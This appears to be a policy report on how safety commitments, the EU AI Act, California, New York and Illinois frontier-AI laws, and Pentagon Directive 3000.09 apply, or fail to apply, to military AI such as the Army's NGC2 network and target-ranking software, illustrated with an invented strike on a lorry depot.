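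GAO published its audit in August 2026, eleven months after the memo. Both of its recommendations concern the Army's schedule and costs. The final defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026 withheld half of the Army's NGC2 money until the service supplied more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. This gives lawmakers power over the Army, but it does not entitle the public to see that information.

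The Army has good reason not to publish a list of flaws before the team has repaired them, because an enemy could use it. That reason weakens after the repairs. The Army could then say how many serious flaws reviewers found, how long the repairs took and who checked them, without describing how to exploit the flaws.

### What defence-technology firms publish about safety

The twelve companies that METR counts as having frontier safety frameworks do not include Anduril, Palantir, Helsing or Shield AI, an American maker of military drones and the software that flies them. These firms talk publicly about responsibility. Shield AI describes its mission as protecting service members and civilians with intelligent systems, and Helsing presents its work as the defence of democracies. These statements explain why the companies make weapons, and in Helsing's case for whom, but do not commit them to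 any particular test.

Palantir has long employed a privacy and civil liberties team, and it sells access controls and activity logs as features of its software. Chiulli found that NGC2 lacked these kinds of protection, so a combined system can lack safeguards even when a firm offers good ones in its own product.

The table compares the main parts of a lab's framework with what Anduril, Palantir and the Army have said about NGC2.

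| Part of a framework | Frontier labs | Anduril and Palantir on NGC2 | The Army on NGC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Dangerous abilities that call for safeguards | Palantir's security authorisations | The authorising official's risk rating |
| Tests | Tests for a short list of catastrophic harms | Speed of firing in a live exercise | Code scans, cyber assessments and field exercises |
| Reporting | Public reports on models and risks | Company articles and replies to the press | Internal memos and test reports; interviews with officials |
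| Outside review | Some use of external testers | The Army's security review | GAO's audit of schedule and costs |

An Impact Level is a standard that software must meet before it may handle sensitive data, which makes it a little like a threshold in an AI lab's safety framework. But it covers only how well the data is protected, so a targeting program could meet it in full and still rank the wrong target first.

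The Army's tests are in some ways more demanding than the labs'. Soldiers use the network for days in a staged battle, with vehicles, snipers and failing connections, whereas labs do much of their testing with set questions and tasks. A lab's framework has the advantage that outsiders can read its promises before anything goes wrong and compare them with what the company does.

A defence-technology firm could make a similar promise without revealing secrets. Anduril might promise to keep an application off its platform until someone outside the development team had reviewed it, and to publish the number of exceptions each year. It might need the Army's permission to publish that number. It could later drop the promise, as a lab can, but people would see that it had.

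### Who signed the joint commitments

Palantir has made one promise of this kind. In September 2023, it and Scale AI were among eight companies that joined the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The signatories agreed to test their AI systems internally and externally, but faced no penalty if they didn't.

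Many of today's frontier safety frameworks are based on the Seoul commitments of 2024. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, Helsing, Shield AI | No | No | No |
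| Palantir | Yes | No | No |
| Scale AI | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Palantir's promise would probably not have prevented the problems with NGC2. Palantir agreed to test its own AI systems, while the unassessed applications that Chiulli described came from third parties. Still, the fact that Palantir signed undermines any claim that a company with military business cannot make a public safety commitment.

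Companies that sign the Seoul commitments agree to set thresholds for severe risks from their frontier models. A firm that trains no such models would have little to write about, so its absence from the list of signatories does not show that it refused to sign. No defence-technology firm signed the 2026 accord either. The closest signatory is xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, a large defence contractor.

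### Why the rules miss these firms

Many of these firms' own models are too small or specialised to reach the thresholds in a lab's safety framework. A vision model that picks out rocket launchers in drone video needs far less computing power than a frontier model and cannot explain how to grow a pathogen, so it is sensible to leave it out of a framework on biological weapons. But once an army connects the model to artillery, its size is a poor guide to the danger. A small model that mistakes lorries for launchers could cause more deaths than a chatbot with much broader abilities.

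The Army can also test what it buys. Unlike most people who buy access to a chatbot, it can inspect the company's code, try the product in a mock battle, and refuse to connect a system it considers unsafe. This is the best argument for leaving defence-technology firms out of rules written for consumer products. The memo supports it, since the Army found the faults without help from any civilian regulator.

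The Army was both the tester and the customer, and it wanted the prototype in the field within weeks. This put pressure on Chiulli, who worked for the Army, and the memo included a complaint about the rush. Another authorising official might have given way. The customer also does not fully share the interests of the people near a target. An army has strong reasons to stop an enemy from reading its plans, but weaker reasons to publish how often its software mistakes civilians for soldiers.

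Secrecy also explains part of the gap. The Army cannot reveal the radio frequencies of a tank brigade or the exact weaknesses of its network. Yet GAO named the main contractors and test events in a public report, and the Army invited journalists to watch soldiers use NGC2 in a simulated battle, so the Army could probably release basic figures on errors and repairs too.

A firm may also rely on another company's model. For example, OpenAI and Anduril agreed to put OpenAI's software into Anduril's systems for shooting down drones, according to dev.ua. OpenAI's framework applies to its model before release. Anduril can fairly say that it did not train the model, and OpenAI that it does not build the defences around it, but an outsider could not learn from either answer whether the finished system works.

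### What an integrator is responsible for

The integrator makes many of the decisions that determine whether a model's mistake leads to harm. In the target-ranking program, the defence-technology firm decides which reports the language model reads and how the list looks on the officer's screen. It could print the date of the oldest report beside each target, or stop the program from ranking a site based on intelligence more than two days old. It could also record which reports the model used and how long the officer spent on them.

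The firm is in the best position to prevent the mistake at the depot, because the frontier lab does not design the product and the officer cannot make these changes in the four minutes before the decision. However, neither the lab's framework nor the joint commitments cover the firm. The main way to hold it to account is through its contract with the Army, and the Army negotiated the NGC2 contract outside the usual purchasing rules.

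Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the number of suppliers grows. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for NGC2, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Each of the 60-odd vendors on the network could truthfully say that its own product was secure, much as Palantir did, while a fault in how the products connect exposed them all. Someone has to be responsible for those connections, and Anduril is the obvious candidate because its software joins the products.

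It would be unfair to hold Anduril responsible for everything, because the Army decides who gets access and how fast the network expands, and its officers choose the targets. An integrator that faced unlimited liability might also exclude small vendors with useful products. A narrower duty would avoid both problems. Anduril could be responsible for checking what it connects, keeping adequate logs and telling the Army promptly about serious faults, while commanders remained responsible for how they used the system.

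### SpaceX as both frontier lab and defence contractor

In February 2026, SpaceX, a major defence contractor, merged with xAI, the frontier lab Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build Grok. Quartz reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and describes SpaceX as a launch provider and satellite operator with billions of dollars in federal contracts. If military work was left out of safety frameworks only because labs and military suppliers were separate companies, this merger should have closed much of the gap in coverage.

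Very little of the gap seems to have closed. According to METR's summary from two months before the deal, xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control but not the choice of targets. The framework's findings about Grok's knowledge of pathogens still apply when the Pentagon uses the model.

The drone-swarm contest, in which SpaceX and xAI competed together, is a harder case. If their software used Grok to interpret a commander's spoken orders, the tests on Grok would still be relevant, but they would not be designed to catch a misunderstood order. If SpaceX trained a separate small model to fly the drones, the framework probably would not apply to that model.

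A SpaceX satellite that relays a targeting order may be essential to a strike, but the company can run it without a frontier model. Rules on rocket launch safety or military communications don't belong in a framework for AI models.

Common ownership does not change the list of harms in xAI's framework, but it could make better testing easier. SpaceX can examine the model, the product around it and the communications link as one system, without asking another company for access. The merger also removes a possible check. When Anthropic objected to certain uses of Claude, it was an independent company that could risk its Pentagon business. If xAI's staff objected to a military use of Grok, they would have to persuade their parent company, which depends on the government for much more than AI contracts.

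Outsiders would find it hard to make up for the loss of that check. Fortune (2026) reported that some countries blocked Grok after it produced sexualised deepfake images of women. Those countries could act because people had seen the images, but outsiders would not see a bad target recommendation on a classified network.

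## Military exclusions in the EU AI Act and US state laws

Laws can bind Anduril or Palantir whether or not the companies make safety promises of their own, but most civil AI laws do not cover military products. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI sold or used only for military purposes. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models but do not require them to assess risks from lawful federal government activity. Most defence-technology firms also fall outside the state laws because they do not train large enough models.

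### How the EU exclusion works

The EU AI Act regulates AI largely as a product. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, while others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 2* exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private firms as well as armies. The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing this wording.

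Article 2(3) also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU for purely military purposes. A German brigade could receive target recommendations from a system running in Texas without bringing that system under the Act.

The word "exclusively" decides most cases. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, sets out how it applies.

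| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm sells a system only to armies | No | Nobody |
| A firm sells the same system to armies and police forces | Yes, but not to the armies' use of it | The firm |
| A police force borrows a military system, even temporarily | Yes, for the police use | The police force |
| An army adopts a civilian product, with or without changes | Not to the army's use | The firm, for its civilian sales |

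The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a company that offers police forces and national security agencies a system for identifying people at a distance, such as by facial recognition. The company must make the system comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency may still use it in ways the Act prohibits for police.

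Whether the Act applies therefore depends on what a system is used for, whoever the customer is. The Act covers police work, even on threats to public security, and the work of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. It also covers the ordinary office work of a defence ministry, which could face stricter EU rules on its recruitment software than on its targeting software. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from a compliance company, classes the recruitment software of ministries and defence contractors as "high-risk", the category that carries duties on documentation and bias testing.

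Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects firms with both civilian and military customers to build at least two versions of a product, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 does not require this, because an army may use the compliant version. Selling one version would often be cheaper, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate product for security agencies would be profitable. If a firm sold only the compliant version, the army would get some benefit from the civilian checks. This would not help with products that have no obvious civilian buyers, such as a program for ranking artillery targets.

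Systems can also move the other way, from armies to police forces. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who points out that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. The Commission expects the new user to verify compliance before using the system. A police force may find that hard if the developer trained the system on classified data and cannot disclose how.

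### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems". The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, separately from the systems built on it, and gives the model's developer its own duties. It is unclear whether a frontier lab still has those duties when its only customer is an army.

The EU AI Act's wording suggests that its military exclusion does not cover AI models. Two other paragraphs of the same article, both on research, exclude "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently knew how to exclude models but did not do so in the military paragraph. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this reading some indirect support, because it treats a lab as placing a model on the market even when the model is supplied inside a larger system. Modulos similarly holds that the duties for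 general-purpose models "fall separately on the model provider", though it is discussing dual-use products and no official ruling confirms its view.

A defence ministry could argue that the Act does not cover models built solely for classified work, because the first sentence of Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security from the whole Act, not just from its rules on AI systems. If France commissioned such a language model, French officials might say that an EU review would intrude on those powers. They might add that a model built to order for one ministry never reaches the EU market.

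The first reading is more convincing for a model with commercial customers, since the lab already has duties because of those customers. The second is more convincing for a model trained from scratch for one ministry. A special version of a commercial model, such as Claude Gov in the United States, would fall in between. The Commission accepts that not every modification creates a new model, so a lightly altered military version might share the original's status. The section of the Commission's guidelines that covers the military exclusion does not mention general-purpose models, and a court may eventually have to decide.

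The answer would make only a limited difference to targeting, because the Act's heaviest duties concern "systemic risk", which it presumes in models trained with more than 10^25 calculations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A lab could run every test in OpenAI's framework for EU and Californian law without checking whether a military model ranks targets well.

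### What California, New York and Illinois exclude

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its scale and its cause, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A frontier model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of the following:

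- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exemption, along with several others that narrowed the bill, while it was under discussion.

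New York and Illinois copied California's federal exemption. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the state's RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, which replaced much of the act's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same federal exemption in the amended version. The firm's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those in California and New York.

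| Law | Status | Lawful federal activity | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Outside "catastrophic risk" | Gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Outside "catastrophic risk" | Began as a separate bill, then took in much of California's text |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Outside "catastrophic risk" | First to require independent safety audits |

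Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the audits are new. They will probably not cover military targeting, because the law excludes it from the definition of catastrophic risk, and an auditor checking how a lab manages that risk has little reason to examine it.

Unlike these exemptions, the EU's removes military products from the law altogether. California excludes only one kind of risk from a definition, and the developer and its model remain covered. Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, with no exception for government customers. If OpenAI supplied a new frontier model only to the Pentagon, it would apparently still have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It could redact passages to protect national security, but would have to describe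 the reason as far as it safely could and keep the full version for five years.

Section 5(d) of SB 53, a less prominent clause, could weaken this considerably. It says the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to reveal that a model existed, the contract would prevail. The Pentagon drafts its own contracts, so it can largely decide how much of the California law applies to the models it buys.

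The exemption covers only lawful activity by the federal government. It does not cover foreign armies or, on the face of it, a contractor's own experiments. If a drone company tested a swarm on private land to win a future contract, it would be hard to call the test an activity of the federal government. If the danger met the rest of the definition, a lab whose model flew that swarm would have to treat it like any other.

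SB 53 repeats the exemption in its protections for whistleblowers. Lab employees who manage the most serious safety risks may tell California's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and the lab may not punish them for it. A danger from lawful military use does not count. The same employees could still report that the lab had broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, and California's general whistleblower law continues to apply.

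### How the size thresholds treat defence-technology firms

Most defence-technology firms fall below the thresholds in California's SB 53, so the question of federal activity does not arise for them. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties, including the safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold, according to the Daily Herald.

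Anduril easily meets the financial threshold, but a narrow vision model is not general-purpose and falls far below the computing threshold. Schwab and colleagues place even two makers of general-purpose models, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, below the computing threshold, based on outside estimates of the computing power they have used.

Firms that adapt another company's model probably fall outside SB 53 too. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. If a weapons maker such as L3Harris fine-tuned a very large open model, that work would count towards the model's total, but L3Harris itself would have used only the small amount of computing power its changes required. The original developer would remain responsible for the model, even after L3Harris had altered it and put it on a military network.

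SpaceX is the main exception. It owns xAI, whose recent Grok models were probably large enough to count as frontier models under SB 53, and the merged company's revenue is far above the law's revenue threshold. SB 53 therefore applies to SpaceX, a major defence contractor, but only in its role as a frontier AI developer.

California's legislators set such high thresholds because they wanted to track risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. They acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may one day need legislation as well. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds. Lowering them might bring in a few more model developers, but it would do little about narrow targeting models, which are dangerous for reasons other than their size.

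### How common military exclusions are

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that leaves out national defence. It also has an exception for national security, which Vogiatzoglou finds hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such exclusion. But the AI convention reminds governments of their other international obligations, and its explanatory report lists the human rights convention among them. Under that older treaty, a person harmed by a security service's AI might therefore have a claim against the state, but not against the company that supplied the software.

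Schwab and colleagues mapped the regulation of general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, India, Israel, Japan and Brazil. None of the twenty hosts a developer at the SB 53 frontier, so the United States and China are not in the sample. They report that exclusions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but they do not count them, so the study does not show that all twenty, or even most of them, have one.

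The study excluded defence and national security because military rules can be secret, which is a problem for any survey of this subject. For civilian rules, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, then asked an outside expert to review the results. If they still found no duty to report serious incidents, they could record that the country lacked one. If the same search found no military rule on testing AI, the army might have no such rule, or it might have a strict one and keep it secret. Any total would therefore be too low by an unknown amount, and the most secretive countries would look the least regulated.

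The study's findings on civilian rules suggest that military exclusions are only part of the problem. Just 22% of the provisions it mapped are in binding law, and only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. In most of these jurisdictions, deleting a military exclusion would extend fairly weak rules to military suppliers, whereas in the EU it would extend much stronger ones.

### Reasons for leaving military AI out

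The EU's first reason for excluding military AI is its limited powers. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU based the AI Act mainly on its authority over the single market. US states have even less authority over armed forces. California cannot regulate how the Pentagon fights, and courts would probably block a state law meant to do so.

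This justifies leaving an army's decisions alone, but it is less persuasive about the products the army buys. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) argued this in 2022, when the Act was still a draft. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which several digital rights groups endorsed, held that the Act would set basic requirements for systems to be accurate, robust and secure and to work as their makers specify, but would not regulate security policy. The EU might, for instance, require Helsing to measure its software's error rate without telling Germany when to use the software.

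Member states could reply that the two are hard to separate in wartime. An army under attack may prefer a drone program that works well enough now to a better one next year. A market regulator is poorly suited to make that choice, and the delay could lead to deaths.

Secrecy is another reason for the exclusions, and Recital 24 covers it by referring to the "operational needs" of national security. If a firm published how often its program mistook lorries for launchers, an enemy might start to disguise launchers as lorries. But a law can require disclosure to an authority without requiring publication. Under SB 53, large labs send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the public cannot request them. A state emergency office would be the wrong recipient for military secrets, but a law could name a different authority.

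The EU's legislators also considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force. The law of armed conflict does contain rules that the AI Act lacks, including one on reviewing new weapons. But it binds states and commanders, while the AI Act's duties fall mostly on suppliers. A civilian provider has to meet the Act's requirements before selling its product, whereas a commander's duty to take precautions in an attack arises later, when an army may already depend on the product. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes purely military systems as unregulated and the gap as dangerous. This is an overstatement, because armies have their own rules, but it is true that the EU places no duty on the firms.

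### Objections to the drafting

ECNL objected that the draft AI Act did not define "military purposes", though it did not ask the EU to drop the military exclusion. The draft referred readers to the EU treaty's chapter on foreign and security policy, but ECNL found that the chapter never uses the phrase. The chapter uses terms such as "operations having military or defence implications", and it covers peacekeeping, disarmament and humanitarian missions as well as combat. ECNL asked whether soldiers on a humanitarian mission could use facial identification with emotion recognition, and whether the answer would change if a civilian team on the same mission operated it. It proposed replacing "military purposes" with the treaty's own phrase and limiting the exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

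The final Act settled some of ECNL's questions. Recital 24 gives humanitarian use as an example of a civilian purpose, which suggests that the Act would apply to the soldiers' cameras. ECNL had also asked about firms that develop military AI without a government order. The exclusion now plainly covers them if they sell only for military use. The Act still does not define "military purposes", and peacekeeping remains a difficult case.

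ECNL objected more strongly to the exclusion for national security, which EU governments had added to the Commission's original proposal. It cited Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally sold for national security. Police forces allegedly used it too, and ECNL linked it to human rights violations around the world. ECNL concluded that no one can tell in advance whether a technology will be used only for national security. Under the final text, the Act applies as soon as the police use such a system, but this safeguard works only if someone outside the police finds out that they are using it.

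In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's highest court held that national security exempts governments from EU law only for purely governmental activity. EU law still applies when they place obligations on private companies in a field it covers. The AI Act's exclusion does not make this distinction, so Vogiatzoglou thinks a court could narrow it. EU data protection law, to which the 2020 ruling still applies, may also cover some security systems that the AI Act does not. Because the ruling concerned national security, however, it would give a weaker basis for challenging the exclusion of weapons.

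### The lorry depot under EU and Californian law

The firm in the invented example sells its target-ranking program only to the US Army and the army of an EU member state. Both use it for purely military purposes, so the program falls outside the AI Act, as does the firm's small vision model. The Act doesn't require the firm to measure how often the program relies on an old report, or to tell anyone when the officer strikes the lorry depot.

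The lab that supplied the language model also sells it commercially, so it has duties under the AI Act whichever reading of Article 2(3) is right, but those duties do not include checking how the model ranks targets.

California's SB 53 does not cover the firm, because the firm has not trained anything close to a frontier model. The lab is presumably a large frontier developer and has to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The strike on the depot would almost certainly not count as one. If the US Army carried it out, the exemption for lawful federal activity would probably apply, since an honest mistake does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

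The European army cannot use that exemption, but the outcome would be the same. An officer chose the target, so the model acted under human oversight. A lawyer might argue that four minutes spent on ten recommendations is not "meaningful" oversight. Even if a court agreed, the law would apply only if the strike killed or seriously injured more than 50 people and would count as murder or assault if a person committed it.

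The European result would change if the firm also sold the program to a civil protection agency, which used it to rank flooded villages for rescue. The program would then have a civilian purpose, and the firm would have to make it comply with the AI Act. The requirements depend on the program's risk class, but accuracy tests could well expose the weakness with old reports, because an agency that trusted one might send its boats to a village that everyone had already left. The army could then use the corrected program, though its strikes would remain outside the Act. The firm could also leave the army's version unchanged and sell the agency a separate one.

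## The Pentagon's own rules for testing AI and autonomous weapons

Defenders of the military exclusions in civil law often argue that armed forces already have stricter rules. For American weapons that choose their own targets, this is largely true on paper. The Pentagon requires realistic tests and two rounds of approval by senior officials, which is more than any lab promises for a chatbot. But the strictest rules do not apply to most software that only recommends targets, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite many of its rules without asking Congress. Since 2025 it has also cut the staff who oversee testing and listed testing among the possible obstacles to faster use of AI.

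### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies from a weapon's design to its use in war. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

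Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. If an operator selects a particular column of enemy tanks, a missile that homes in on that column is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous because it selects which tanks to hit.

| System | Who or what selects the target | Tests under the directive | Senior approval |
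|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a chosen tank | Operator | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision | Weapon | Yes | No |
| Drone that hunts for any tank of one model | Weapon | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Program that recommends targets and is not part of a weapon | Officer | No | No |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | Software | No | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Nobody | No | No |

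The directive also leaves out mines and unguided munitions. Some of these exclusions make sense, since an ordinary artillery shell has no autonomy to test. Excluding cyber weapons is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a program that spreads by itself could shut down a hospital.

### Two rounds of senior approval

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials review it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

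The first review mostly concerns plans. Officials check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. By the second review, the military must have gathered evidence from tests, trained the operators, shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves, and set up monitoring for changes in the weapon's data or surroundings.

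A firm can build a prototype before the first review, because formal development starts only after early design work. The second review is harder to avoid, because the Department of Defense directive treats a prototype as fielded once troops use it in operations, whatever kind of contract paid for it. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. For example, a drone approved for attacking warships at sea would probably need new approval before it was used against lorries in a town.

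Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, since a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to react. These systems can still make deadly mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would require notice of these waivers under federal law but would not limit them.

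Everyone who takes part in a senior review works for the government, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons have been reviewed or how many have failed the review.

### Tests against an enemy that adapts

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, even those exempt from senior review. Verification checks that the hardware and software meet their specifications. Developmental tests look for faults while engineers are still working on the weapon, and operational tests show whether ordinary troops can use it under realistic conditions.

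Realistic conditions include an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon. If a vision model recognises rocket launchers by their long tubes, an enemy might hide the tubes under canvas or strap drainpipes to a lorry as a decoy. Testers have to consider such tricks, as well as hacking and unexpected behaviour. They must also check that software changes made after the first operational tests have not damaged the weapon's safety features.

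These rules cover how the finished product behaves where people will use it, which the labs' frameworks mostly leave out. They also apply however the military buys a weapon, including through a fast "other transaction" agreement like the one the Army used for Anduril's NGC2 prototype.

The directive gives no acceptable error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive makes the research chief responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because a gun defending a ship in mid-ocean endangers fewer bystanders than a drone over a city. But without a published figure for any weapon, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the Pentagon's standards are.

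### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive is best known for requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

A commander who releases ten drones to attack rocket launchers on one ridge for an hour has judged the place, the time and the type of target. Under the directive, that could be enough human judgment, even if nobody looks at the individual launchers before the drones strike. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

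Flexible wording makes sense because a person has time to examine a bridge before ordering an attack on it, but not to examine each of thirty incoming missiles. The drawback is that the Pentagon decides what is appropriate in each case. In June 2026 a Pentagon official publicly stated that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive does not require this.

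### Why most targeting software falls outside

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The hypothetical target-ranking program cannot fire anything, so its maker could call it planning software and ignore the directive.

The Army could argue the opposite. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services needed to use them. If an officer's approval sent coordinates straight from the program to a howitzer, the combination might count as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive's definition includes weapons that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator.

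This could help prevent the strike on the lorry depot. Testers would have to try the program under realistic conditions, which could include out-of-date reports. The directive also requires data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", so the officer might see that the report of rocket launchers was old. But the program would still not need senior approval, because an officer selects each target. The directive sets no minimum time for that choice, so four minutes for ten targets might well satisfy it.

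CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This fits how armies now fight, since a software mistake can send an accurate missile to the wrong building. In practice, though, it is hard to decide where the chain begins. Weather forecasts and maps also feed into targeting, and three senior officials could not review every update to them. The Pentagon could instead require realistic tests for any program that names or ranks targets, and keep senior approval for weapons that attack by themselves.

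NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, its official guidance on choosing what to strike. The revision was approved in April 2026, but the Pentagon has not released it. It describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

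### The weaker rules for the rest of military AI

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles still apply to AI outside weapons. They require each tool to have a defined use, tests for that use throughout its life, and a way to be switched off. A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, including Maven.

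For weapons, Directive 3000.09 makes the principles part of the approval process. For other tools they have less force. Alissa Czyz, who led the audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives her comments and the results of GAO's survey of officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically:

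- Six had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use.

The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. Most of the teams had also taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Even so, a targeting program can perform worse after testing if the enemy changes its vehicles or a supplier changes the model, and only monitoring would reveal this.

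Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office promoting the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. A council meant to help the Pentagon's branches solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the staff who organised it were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

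### Legal reviews of new weapons

Armed forces also have lawyers review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires countries that have joined it to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a complete one before fielding.

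American military lawyers ask whether the law specifically bans a weapon, whether it is designed to cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a lawful target. These questions are more useful for poison gas or a blinding laser than for software that is right most of the time. A program that mistakes one lorry in fifty for a launcher is not inherently indiscriminate, and a lawyer might approve it on condition that an officer checks its results. How the army later uses the program determines whether officers have time for those checks.

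Software also changes more often than artillery. The Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews of modified weapons as well as new ones, but a supplier may update a language model every few months. A lawyer who approved one version has little basis for judging the next unless testers measure its errors again.

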